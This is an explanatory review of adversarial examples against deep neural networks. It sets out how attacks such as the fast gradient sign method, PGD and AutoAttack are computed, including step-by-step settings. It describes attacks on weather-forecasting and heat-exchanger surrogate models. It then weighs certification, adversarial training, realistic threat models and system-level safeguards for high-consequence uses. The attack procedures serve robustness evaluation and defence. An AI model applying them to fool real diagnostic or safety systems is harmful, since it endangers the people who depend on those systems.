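# Adversarial Input Perturbations as a Failure of Deep Neural Networks in High-Consequence Uses

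## What an adversarial perturbation is and how one is found

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make a neural network err and usually too small for a person to notice. Adding one to a photograph, a medical scan or a set of sensor readings produces an adversarial example, an input that looks the same as before but gets a different answer from the network. *Optimization by Directional Attacks* (2025) gives an example using ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, and a picture in which no input value changes by more than 0.01. The picture looks unchanged, but the network labels it "Crane" with nearly 100% confidence.

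Networks that fail in this way can be very accurate on ordinary inputs, so the weakness came as a surprise. Most of the research and its vocabulary concern image classifiers.

### Scores, loss and gradient

An image classifier is a function that takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and returns a list of scores, one per label. The label with the highest score is the classifier's answer. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three values per pixel, so the input is a list of 150,528 numbers. The classifier computes the scores through layers of simple arithmetic, whose constants (the weights) come from training.

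Each possible image corresponds to a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The classifier divides that space into regions and assigns a label to each. The decision boundary is the surface where the label changes, and an adversarial perturbation is a small change that moves an image across it.

Training requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. A formula converts the network's scores into confidences that add up to one, and most classifiers then use the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the confidence in the correct label. This loss is close to zero when p is close to one and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Each training step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and then adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss.

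An attacker runs the same calculation but holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input. This gradient consists of 150,528 slopes, one for each pixel value. Attacks need little computation because a single backward pass through the network yields all of these slopes, which takes roughly as much computation as one training step on one picture.

### How small is small

A norm measures a perturbation's size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one input value, and the L2 norm is the perturbation's ordinary straight-line length. The two can differ greatly for the same perturbation. If every value in a 224 × 224 colour image changes by 8 steps out of 255, the L-infinity norm is 8/255, or about 0.03, while the L2 norm is about 12.

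A test of robustness fixes a perturbation budget ε, the largest perturbation allowed in a stated norm. All the inputs within this budget of a given input make up its norm ball. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the usual definition, in which an adversarial example for a classifier f and an input x with true label y is a point x′ = x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack has the stricter aim f(x′) = t, where t is a wrong label the attacker picks in advance.

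The budget is an imperfect convention. Nobody will notice if a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, yet the shifted copy usually lies far outside any norm ball in common use. Conversely, a perturbation within 8/255 can change what a person sees in a small picture. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked their most robust network within that budget on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small colour pictures in ten classes. From a small study with human judges, they estimated that about a tenth of the attacked pictures no longer fitted their original label.

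### The discovery in 2013

People were evading classifiers before deep learning. Spammers reworded their messages to get past filters, and *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field by Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, traces the first systematic evasion attacks to studies of linear classifiers that used spam as their running example. More people then came to believe that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade.

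*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013 conference paper, reposted 2017) treats evasion as a minimisation problem. A detector gives each file x a score g(x), which is higher the more malicious the file appears. Starting from a malicious file x⁰, the attacker minimises g(x) while keeping the distance d(x, x⁰) below a limit. The algorithm follows the gradient of g downhill and, whenever a step leaves the permitted region, projects the point back onto the region's edge. Biggio and colleagues tested it on detectors that used keyword counts to identify malicious PDF files. They allowed the attacker only to add content, because content cannot easily be removed from a PDF without corrupting it. Adding five to ten keywords was nearly always enough to evade a linear detector.

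In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". For a picture x and a wrong label l, they instead looked for the smallest perturbation r, in the L2 norm, such that f(x + r) = l and every pixel value stayed within its legal range. Because this is hard to solve exactly, they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for label l, and searched for the smallest weight on size at which the label still flipped. The method worked on every sample they tried, for every network they studied. It made the image classifier AlexNet label randomly chosen photographs as ostriches, with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two steps on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

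### One step along the signs of the gradient

This search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, which follows from treating the loss as a straight line near the input. Write gᵢ for the slope of the loss in pixel value i. Then

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

and each δᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε. Every term in the sum is largest when δᵢ goes to the end of its range that matches the sign of gᵢ: +ε where the slope is positive, −ε where it is negative. The best perturbation under this approximation is therefore

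δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This is the fast gradient sign method. The sizes of the slopes drop out of the formula, and every pixel value uses up its full budget, even those that hardly matter.

This method is crude but effective. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and let each pixel change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a large change, but people can still read the digits. A type of network that normally misclassified about 1% of the digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The error rate of a linear model trained to tell 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

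### Why the direction matters so much

That linear case shows how changes too small to notice can add up to a large one. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 pixel values of a colour picture, and each weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. Changing one pixel value by the full 8/255 shifts the score by only about 0.00003.

Now move all of them by 8/255, each in the direction that lowers the score. The small shifts all have the same sign, so they add up:

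150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.7

Next, move every pixel value by the same 8/255 but choose each direction by the toss of a coin. About half the shifts cancel the other half. What remains typically grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, which is about 388:

388 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.012

The two perturbations are the same size in both the L-infinity and L2 norms, but the worst-case one moves the score 388 times as far as the random one. If the score is the logarithm of the odds in favour of a label and the network starts at 90% confidence, the worst-case perturbation takes it to about 7%, while the random one takes it to 89.9% or 90.1%.

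Repeating the coin tosses would not help, because even a tenth of the worst-case shift lies nearly 39 standard deviations from the average random shift. Goodfellow and colleagues note that, in general, the worst-case shift is ε·m·n for n inputs whose weights have average size m. It therefore grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the largest change to any one input stays the same. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. Here, with the input change measured in the L-infinity norm, it is 150,528 × 0.001, or about 150.

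Deep networks are not linear, so why they behave similarly is a separate question, but the gap between random and worst-case changes clearly exists in them too. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where black and white are only 1 apart. People could hardly read the results, yet about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial examples had a distortion of only about 0.06, a sixteenth as much, but the network they were made for misclassified every one.

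A test with random noise therefore reveals very little about the worst case. It does measure a useful quantity, probabilistic robustness, which is the chance that an answer survives a perturbation drawn at random from a stated distribution. The distinction matters outside the laboratory because no one steers the disturbances that a network ordinarily meets. Natural corruptions are degradations that arise without intent, such as noise, blur, compression and changes of brightness. Distribution shift is broader and covers any difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it meets in use, such as a new scanner or hospital. Both can be far larger than 8/255, and neither follows the gradient. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial of October 2026, Brau, Piras and colleagues observe that adversarial perturbations take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless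 they are fairly large.

### Many small steps

The gradient-sign method trusts a straight-line approximation across the whole budget. In a deep network the slopes change along the way, so it pays to take a short step, recompute the gradient and step again. This is projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack. Its update is

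xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

where xᵗ is the picture after t steps, α is the length of a step and Π is the projection back into the norm ball. With the settings that Bartoldson and colleagues used to make attacked pictures for training (ε = 8/255, α = 2/255, ten steps), it runs as follows.

1. Start from the original picture plus a random perturbation inside the norm ball. Different starting points lead to different results, so a careful tester repeats the whole attack from several.
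2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current picture, and keep only the sign of each entry.
3. Move every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction of its sign, which raises the loss.
4. Wherever a value now differs from the original by more than 8/255, set it back to exactly 8/255 away. For the L-infinity norm the projection is no more than this clipping. Clip to the legal range of pixel values as well.
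5. Return to step 2 until ten steps are done, then check whether the label has changed.

Ten steps of 2/255 could move a pixel value 20/255 from its starting point, so clipping is needed to keep the change within the limit. Taking several steps lets a value reverse direction when its slope changes sign, which the one-step method cannot do.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation in the ball, because the loss has many peaks and the method climbs a nearby one. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The end points were far apart, but their losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist.

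### Robust accuracy, and why attacks overstate it

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Researchers cannot test every point in a norm ball, so they run the strongest attacks they have and count the inputs that the network still classifies correctly.

A successful attack proves that a network can be fooled on a given input, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it can't, because the search may have been poor. Measured robustness is therefore an upper bound on true robustness, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Biggio and colleagues ran into this problem in their 2013 work on PDF malware detectors. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade than the other detectors, until they saw that the networks' score was almost flat around many malicious files. The gradient there was close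 to zero, so the search stopped soon after it began. When they added a term that pulled the search towards legitimate files, they could evade the neural networks too.

A defence can hide the gradient without moving the decision boundary, a recurring fault that *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) calls gradient masking. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explain how this can happen by accident. When a network is extremely confident, p is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero. In one published defence, this rounding turned nearly every entry of the gradient to zero. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which does not change the network's answers, restored the gradient and gave a much more accurate assessment.

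Their remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the person who runs it:

- Two are versions of PGD that set their own step length. They start with steps of 2ε and check progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, they halve the step and resume from the best point so far. One version uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss built from differences between scores, which rescaling cannot flatten.
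- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It makes random changes to the picture and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries, so gradient masking does not stop it.

Croce and Hein ran the set of attacks on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 models. These defences came from leading conferences, and their inventors had tested them, mostly with PGD. So the tight clustering of losses that Mądry and colleagues observed on the networks they studied does not justify confidence in PGD on every network. On networks without masked gradients, the difference between PGD and the full set is small. Bartoldson and colleagues put it at about one percentage point for a 40-step PGD attack.

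*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the field's reference leaderboard, adopted AutoAttack to measure robustness, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool there. Because an attack can miss perturbations that would fool the model, AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein call it a minimal test. The leaderboard also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular defence, since a designer could otherwise learn to beat only the four attacks that make up AutoAttack.

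A lower bound on robust accuracy requires proof. A certificate guarantees that no perturbation below a stated size, the certified radius, changes the network's answer on a given input. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property of a network holds for every input in a region, or to find an input that violates it. Suppose that, out of 100 test pictures, the network gets 30 wrong either with or without an attack, and certificates cover 40 that it answers correctly. Its true robust accuracy on those pictures is then between 40% and 70%.

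### Attacks without access to the network

The gradient-based methods described so far assume that the attacker has the network's weights. Such attacks are called white-box attacks. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the weights and has two main ways to work without them.

An attacker without access to the target network's gradients can query the network and learn from its outputs, as Square Attack does. The attacker can also train a substitute network, attack that with gradients, and hope that the same perturbation works on the target. Biggio and colleagues tested this second method with PDF files. They trained substitutes on only 100 files, a fifth as many as the target was trained on, and labelled them using the target's outputs. When the attack didn't also push files towards legitimate examples, evasion succeeded only slightly less often than with full knowledge of the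 target.

A perturbation transfers when it is made for one network but also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training pictures in half and trained a network of the same design on each half. Perturbations that fooled the first network on every test picture raised the second network's error rate to 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. The second network's error rate rose to 43% when the perturbations were enlarged by about two thirds, to a distortion of 0.1, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

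Secrecy helps more in some cases than in others. The best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against white-box attacks and more than 64% against transferred ones. That difference is useful, but the network still got about a third of the images wrong under transferred attacks. An attacker who can query the target directly does not need to transfer an attack from another network.

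### Outputs that are numbers

Many networks in science and engineering are regression models, which output a quantity such as a temperature, or a whole field of such quantities, rather than a label. They have no decision boundary to cross, but the method of attack is nearly the same. The attacker replaces the classification loss with the error in the output, or with the output itself, and follows its gradient as before. The attacker can also choose whether the prediction errs upwards or downwards by changing the sign of the step, as *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks* (2025) showed with predictions of signal loss in 5G wireless networks.

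In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, Google's weather-forecasting network, by adding noise to the observations it starts from. They limited the noise to 0.25% of the standard deviation of the ordinary error in short-range forecasts, which they considered a cautious estimate of what control over one satellite would allow. In the forecast for a chosen city two days ahead, they could raise wind speed by 30.7 metres per second on average, temperature by 24.6 °C, or twelve-hour rainfall by 221 millimetres. They assumed white-box access, which is realistic here because developers of such models generally publish them.

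*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack closer to nuclear engineering that uses no gradients. It targeted surrogate models, which are networks trained to imitate a slow physics simulation with a fraction of the computation. Each network predicted pressure and flow throughout a heat exchanger from 102 inputs (the speed and temperature of the incoming coolant, and the heat flux at 100 points along a wall), with a typical error of about 1.5%. The attack used only the networks' outputs to search for changes to a few inputs within physical limits. In the most vulnerable of the four designs, altering three inputs pushed the error above 30% in 94.5% of test cases, compared with 1.0% for random changes to three inputs within the same limits. Perturbations found for that design succeeded against the others only 2 to 6%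 of the time.

The budget behind these figures limits how many inputs change, but the individual changes are not tiny. In typical examples, the coolant's speed goes from about 4.5 to 4.8 metres per second. The reported error is the difference between the model's predictions before and after the change. This is the right measure if someone has falsified a sensor reading while the coolant's actual flow stays the same. If the coolant really did speed up, part of that difference would be a correct response.

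### What makes a use high-consequence

A high-consequence use is one in which a wrong output can kill people or cause serious and lasting loss. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, considers many of its mission-critical applications "high regret", meaning that "faulty decisions can risk human safety or incur significant costs". In medical diagnosis, a misread scan can leave a cancer untreated or send a healthy patient into surgery. In stockpile stewardship, the US programme that keeps nuclear weapons safe and reliable without nuclear explosive tests, an error in a surrogate model could distort a judgement about a weapon, and no test explosion would be carried out to check that judgement.

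## Four views of what the weakness means for high-consequence use

Researchers agree that deep networks are prone to adversarial perturbations, but disagree about what a hospital or a weapons laboratory should do about it. Some want a mathematical guarantee before anyone relies on a network. Some expect better training to remove the weakness. Others think small perturbations distract from the changes that break systems in use. Safety engineers assume that any network will sometimes fail, and rely on the system around it for safety. Few people hold only one of these views, and several of those named below have worked on two or three of them.

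### Guarantees come first

In *Safe and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a summary of a project at Lawrence Livermore, Bhavya Kailkhura writes that a network's behaviour can become highly unpredictable when conditions in use differ from those in development, whether an attacker or ordinary corruption causes the difference. Kailkhura wants "strong assurance" where errors have serious consequences, and the project aimed to provide the mathematics for it. Hyland (2022), in *Assured and robust…or bust*, a notice from the same laboratory, lists fusion experiments, radiation detectors, and materials science for stockpile stewardship among the missions that need such assurance.

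In the talk slides *Robust and Efficient Machine Learning for Mission-Critical Applications*, Kailkhura argues that the usual practice of training on one set of data and testing on another gives a false sense of security, because an "attacker/nature" can send inputs that differ from the test set. No test set could be large enough to cover them all. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and a budget of 8/255 lets each value take up to 17 levels, so the norm ball around one picture can hold about 10³⁷⁸⁰ different pictures.

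Kailkhura also notes that researchers broke almost all heuristic defences soon after publication. Brau and colleagues extend the criticism to adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs perturbed to raise its error. The attacks that generate these inputs can miss the worst perturbation, so the training minimises an underestimate of the worst-case loss.

A proof covers every input in a region at once. Kailkhura's team replaces each curved operation in the network with two straight lines, one never below the curve and one never above it. Chaining these lines from layer to layer gives an upper and a lower limit on every score across the whole region. If the lower limit for the correct label is above the upper limits for all the others, no input in the region can change the answer, however much computation an attacker uses. The team also builds the limits into training to make the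 finished network easier to prove things about. Kailkhura offers this as a reply to people who think deep networks are black boxes that nobody can guarantee anything about. The proof needs only the network's arithmetic, which is known exactly, and not an explanation of why the weights work.

Tarraf (2019), in *Our Future Lies in Making AI Robust and Verifiable*, made a similar argument about national security while at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. Engineers normally take robustness to small changes for granted. She sees adversarial examples as a symptom that this property is missing rather than as evidence of clever attackers, since the same example will often fool many different networks. She cites as a precedent the X-15, an experimental aircraft that broke up in 1967 and killed its pilot, partly because of a faulty flight control system that adjusted itself in the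 air. Engineers had put a learning system in charge of a physical one before they understood how the learning system failed. She writes that "we cannot trust what we cannot verify", but she is less strict than Kailkhura about what counts as verification, and accepts extensive testing or simulation if it has some mathematical foundation.

The sharpest criticism of this position comes from people who work on certificates. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, point out that a certificate gives a distance to the nearest input with a different answer. It doesn't show that the answer is right, or that nobody has tampered with the input, since an adversarial example can also have a certificate. A classifier that gave every input the same label with the same confidence would have a certificate for every input but would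 be useless.

How much this matters depends on what we know about the disturbance. Suppose someone altered a scan by at most ε before a hospital received it, and the network's answer on the received scan has a certified radius r.

- If r is larger than ε, the original lies inside the certified region. The network would have given the original the same answer, so the tampering achieved nothing, although the answer may have been wrong all along.
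- If ε is larger than r, the scan may be a successful adversarial example with a valid certificate.

So the certificate protects the hospital only when combined with a limit on ε in the right norm, and that limit cannot be derived mathematically. Someone has to justify it from what they know about the scanner, the network connection and the people with access. Cullen and colleagues add that a rotation usually falls outside the norms that certificates cover. They also fear that organisations will drop other precautions once a system is called "certified", and they advise keeping certificates from outsiders, because an attacker can use them to narrow the search for an adversarial input.

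Brau and colleagues concede the main point, that if the network is confidently wrong about an input, a certificate shows only that it stays confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Researchers can exclude such cases from the count on a test set because they know the labels, but nobody has the label for a new patient. This leaves a narrower case for proof, which is that a certificate removes one cause of error, perturbations up to a stated size, but does not remove the others.

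### Better learning will remove the weakness

Ordinary training rewards a network for correct answers on the training inputs and asks nothing of it in between. Those who put their hope in learning see the fragility as a result of that omission, so the remedy is to ask for more. The classic statement is the one that Mądry and colleagues gave in 2017. They proposed to choose the weights θ that solve

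min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, which projected gradient descent solves approximately. The minimum outside is ordinary training. In practice, the procedure alternates between attacking the current network and training it on the attacked inputs. If the whole expression becomes small, no perturbation within the budget can cause a large loss on a typical training input.

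The field has spent so long on norm balls, which few people think are realistic, because they make labelling easy. Testing a network away from its test set requires somebody to supply the correct labels, but a picture very close to a labelled one can be given the same label without asking anyone. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) recount in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the norm ball as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems.

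Human vision gives some grounds for optimism, since the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, try to explain this difference. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a label as the set of all inputs to which the network gives that label with high confidence, usually above 90%. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this manifold extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, whereas they estimate that natural pictures of one class vary in only about 20.

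Salvatore and colleagues argue that, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, the network confidently classifies exponentially more inputs as cats than any person would, and most of these look like noise. A set that extends in nearly every direction fills nearly all of the space, so any picture of a dog is only a small perturbation away from an input that the network confidently classifies as a cat. They conclude that a network cannot be robust until its concepts are about as low-dimensional as human ones. They hope that this diagnosis will lead to ideas for solving the problem "once and for all".

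If they are right, filters and other additions around an unchanged network cannot fix the weakness, because it comes from what the network has learned. Salvatore and colleagues offer low dimension as a condition that robust networks must meet, but nobody trained the networks they examined to meet it directly. It is still unknown whether training for low dimension would make a network robust, or whether low dimension only accompanies robustness.

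An operator of a high-consequence system has another reason to hesitate, because training can make failures rarer without showing which inputs still cause them. Supporters of better learning can answer that a proof is worth little if the network it describes is weak. Brau and colleagues partly support this answer by explaining that being hard to fool and being easy to certify are independent properties. A network may be very hard to fool even though nobody can prove anything about it, while a simple linear classifier is trivial to certify but may have certified radii too small to be useful.

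### Small perturbations are the wrong test

Gilmer and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain at the time, reviewed dozens of papers on defences against small perturbations and asked what real threat each defence addressed. Nearly all the papers assumed that the attacker receives an ordinary input picked at random and may change it only within a norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues then sorted what attackers can do in practice by how tightly circumstances constrain them.

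| What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A given input, altered so slightly that nobody can tell | None that they found compelling |
| A given input, altered freely as long as its content survives | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match, cropped or re-filmed to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past a face-recognition camera while guards look on |
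| Any input that carries a certain payload | Spam, or malware that still has to run |
| Anything at all | A face presented to a stolen phone to unlock it |

Only the top row resembles the usual rules. In the others, the attacker has easier and more reliable options than a computed perturbation. Papers on defences most often give the example of a stop sign with tiny alterations that a self-driving car misreads. Gilmer and colleagues reply that anyone who wants the car to miss the sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car's designers must already make it safe at a junction with no visible sign. Once they have done so, the subtle attack gains the attacker very little.

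They also propose a simple check on any claimed defence, which they call the test set attack. The attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the network gets one wrong. Against a classifier with a 5% error rate, this takes about twenty attempts on average. Many of the defences they reviewed raised the error rate on ordinary inputs, and so made this attack easier. That higher error rate would also matter in a hospital that no one is attacking. If a defence against perturbations that may never arrive lowers ordinary accuracy by a few percentage points, the network makes more errors on patients every day.

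Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's own authors, disagreed with part of this and said so in a separate subsection. What matters for security, Goodfellow argues there, is whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many networks, and the number of errors on a random test set does not capture that. The sensible course is to estimate how often an attacker will be present. Let q be that share of inputs. A defence is worth having if

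q × (errors it prevents under attack) > (1 − q) × (errors it adds otherwise)

where both quantities in brackets are rates. For one adversarially trained network that the paper discusses, the two sides balance at q = 7.1%. Few operators would expect one input in fourteen to come from an attacker. But this calculation gives every error the same weight. If an error that an attacker picks does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the balance falls to about 0.8%. In a high-consequence use the answer depends heavily on those weights, and they have to come from someone who knows the application.

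As an alternative to testing with small perturbations, Gilmer and colleagues suggest using families of changes that leave an image's content intact, with some families kept out of training and used only for testing. Robey pursues a related idea in a doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024). After a first part on perturbations, Robey turns to distribution shift, where the task is to train a network on data from several sources, such as different hospitals, so that it also works on data from a new source. Some of the thesis's methods learn from the data how images vary between settings, then use this variation in training in place of the small perturbations of adversarial training. Robey tries these methods in medical imaging, among other fields.

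Robey does not dismiss small perturbations, and neither do Gilmer and colleagues. They object only to papers that claim to improve security, and they accept that errors found by optimisation are "still just errors" and worth removing where possible. They also allow that a realistic case of the top row might yet turn up. Their argument is about priorities. It is strongest where an attacker or an accident can change the input in many ways, and weaker where a person will inspect the altered input closely before acting on it.

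### Safety must come from the surrounding system

Engineers who build aircraft controls and railway signals do not expect flawless components. In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee of the US National Academies takes the same approach to neural networks. It compares an accuracy of 97.0% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a common requirement for safety-critical systems of one error in a billion. The ImageNet error rate is 30 million times the required rate, and the committee does not believe that existing machine-learning methods can close the gap alone. It writes that machine-learning components "will never be perfect", so designers have to build systems that meet the required failure rate from components that do not.

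Redundancy is the traditional way to do this. Suppose that each of several channels is wrong 3% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that the system stops safely whenever they disagree. Two channels would then both be wrong about once in 1,100 cases, and six would all be wrong less than once in a billion. The committee's example adds radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to a camera, so that the car still has other sensor data when image recognition fails. The committee also wants networks to report their uncertainty for each case, so that another part of the system can take over when confidence is low.

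Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have worked out the most detailed version of this position. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) starts from the principles that engineers already use for conventional computer systems. Their later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), explains why these principles lead to a different treatment of neural networks. Testing alone is never enough for a critical system, because engineers must also know how it works and how it fails. They can know this about conventional software but not about a neural network, so Bloomfield and Rushby treat the network as an untrusted black box and have something else check it while it runs. They call their aim the "safe use of AI", as opposed to "safe AI".

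The designer therefore begins with the system's purpose and the harms it could do, derives from these how dependable it must be, and only then decides how much to let the network do. The safeguards include external monitors, components of different design, partitions that stop a fault from spreading, and a safe state to fall back on, arranged so that no single failure causes an accident. Tarraf cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a failure of verification, but her account equally shows what happens without these safeguards. The aircraft's automatic control took its readings from one of two sensors and ignored all other input.

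Some of the same thinking appears in computer security. Gilmer and colleagues write that a defender may have options that don't require changing the classifier. A voice assistant can announce each command it receives, which exposes hidden commands. Apple's Face ID uses a depth map and a heat map of the face as well as the picture. If someone makes a number plate that a traffic camera misreads, the photograph may just be sent to a human reviewer.

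This position is weakest in its assumption that channels fail independently. The six-channel calculation fails if one disturbance defeats several channels together, as a perturbation that transfers between networks does. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard may need a neural network too, since it is hard to perceive a road or a tumour by other means. They ask for checkers that are diverse and "demonstrably more reliable" than the systems they monitor. To demonstrate that, the designer must answer the questions about testing and proof that the architecture was meant to avoid. Some uses allow another kind of check. For example, the simulation behind a surrogate model can check it on selected cases, although checking every case would lose the speed that justified the surrogate.

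### Where the views are compatible

Much of the difference between these views comes from researchers working on different parts of the problem. Kailkhura's programme combines proof with training, and Kailkhura also co-authored the study by Bartoldson and colleagues of how far adversarial training can go. The programme also aims to address natural corruptions, and its methods apply, in principle, to any change that someone can describe mathematically. Robey's thesis has a chapter on certificates for real-world distribution shifts, which combines the demand for guarantees with the criticism that norm balls are too small.

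Work on better learning and work on larger input changes may also turn out to be the same project. Gilmer and others argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that errors on adversarial examples and errors on randomly corrupted images are two signs of the same phenomenon. If so, reducing one kind of error should reduce the other, and a defence that leaves errors in noise unchanged deserves suspicion.

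The safety engineers also support work on the network itself. The National Academies committee asks for components that remain accurate under a known range of disturbances, and for verification methods that scale to larger networks. Bloomfield and Rushby call internal improvements "welcome and necessary" but insufficient. In *Lab Manager*, Michelle Gaulin reported that George Pappas, who co-supervised Robey's thesis, describes "a critical gap" between what machine learning delivers and what a safety-critical system needs.

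The four views conflict in practice when money is short or somebody has to approve a system. A hospital buying a network to read scans would ask for certificates if it followed Kailkhura's reasoning, and for results from scanners new to the network if it followed that of Gilmer and colleagues. Bloomfield and Rushby would ask what happens to the patient after a wrong reading. A supplier who has spent the whole budget on adversarial training may have no good answer to any of them. Few buyers can insist on everything, and a network that meets one demand well may do worse on another.

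### The questions on which they part

Which demand should come first depends largely on six matters of fact.

- Can the cause be removed? If fragility follows from how networks currently learn, better learning could end it. If it follows from high-dimensional geometry or from limited data, it will persist in some form, and the case for external safeguards grows.
- How far can training go? Adversarial training has raised robust accuracy a great deal on small pictures. The disagreement is over whether more data and computation will bring it to a level that a high-consequence use could accept.
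- How far can proof go? A demand for certificates is reasonable only if verifiers can handle the networks that people want to use, and if the certified radii are large enough to matter.
- Does robustness to small perturbations carry over to larger changes? Goodfellow and colleagues hoped in 2014 that it would. Gilmer and colleagues thought by 2018 that it did not seem to.
- Does the weakness cause harm in the fields at issue? Most of the arguments above use photographs and road signs. A chest X-ray or a simulation of a weapon component has different inputs, different disturbances and different people checking the result.
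- Does the failure need an attacker? Tarraf and Brau and colleagues think that the weakness matters whether or not anyone exploits it. If worst-case perturbations almost never arise by chance, however, a laboratory with closed networks and trusted staff has less to fear from them than from a change of equipment.

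## Why deep networks are susceptible, and whether the cause can be removed

Researchers at first blamed adversarial examples on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting. They have since proposed many other causes but have not agreed on one. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models through the Lens of Intermediate Spectral* (2026) lists proposed causes ranging from the geometry of decision boundaries to noisy gradients and badly scaled weights. Five explanations bear most directly on whether the weakness can be removed. They lead to different conclusions, partly because "cannot be removed" can mean either that no classifier could be robust or that a robust one is possible only by giving up something else, such as accuracy or a compact size.

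### Local linearity

Contrary to the first guess, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. In a linear model, many small aligned changes to the input add up to a large change in the output, as the earlier example with 150,528 pixel values showed. Deep networks are not linear overall, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because this makes them easier to train. One common part, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Older networks used S-shaped curves, but people tuned them to stay mostly in the nearly straight middle.

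The main evidence for the linear account is that an attack derived from a linear approximation works on deep networks. On CIFAR-10, this attack, the fast gradient sign method, made a convolutional network misclassify 87% of pictures, with an average confidence of 97% in the wrong labels. Unlike extreme nonlinearity, the linear account also explains why shallow linear classifiers have the same weakness and why one perturbation often fools networks of different designs. It also predicts that training with random noise should help little, because the noise's effects mostly cancel. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with random changes as large as the attack's, it still misclassified 86% of attacked digits, compared with 89% before.

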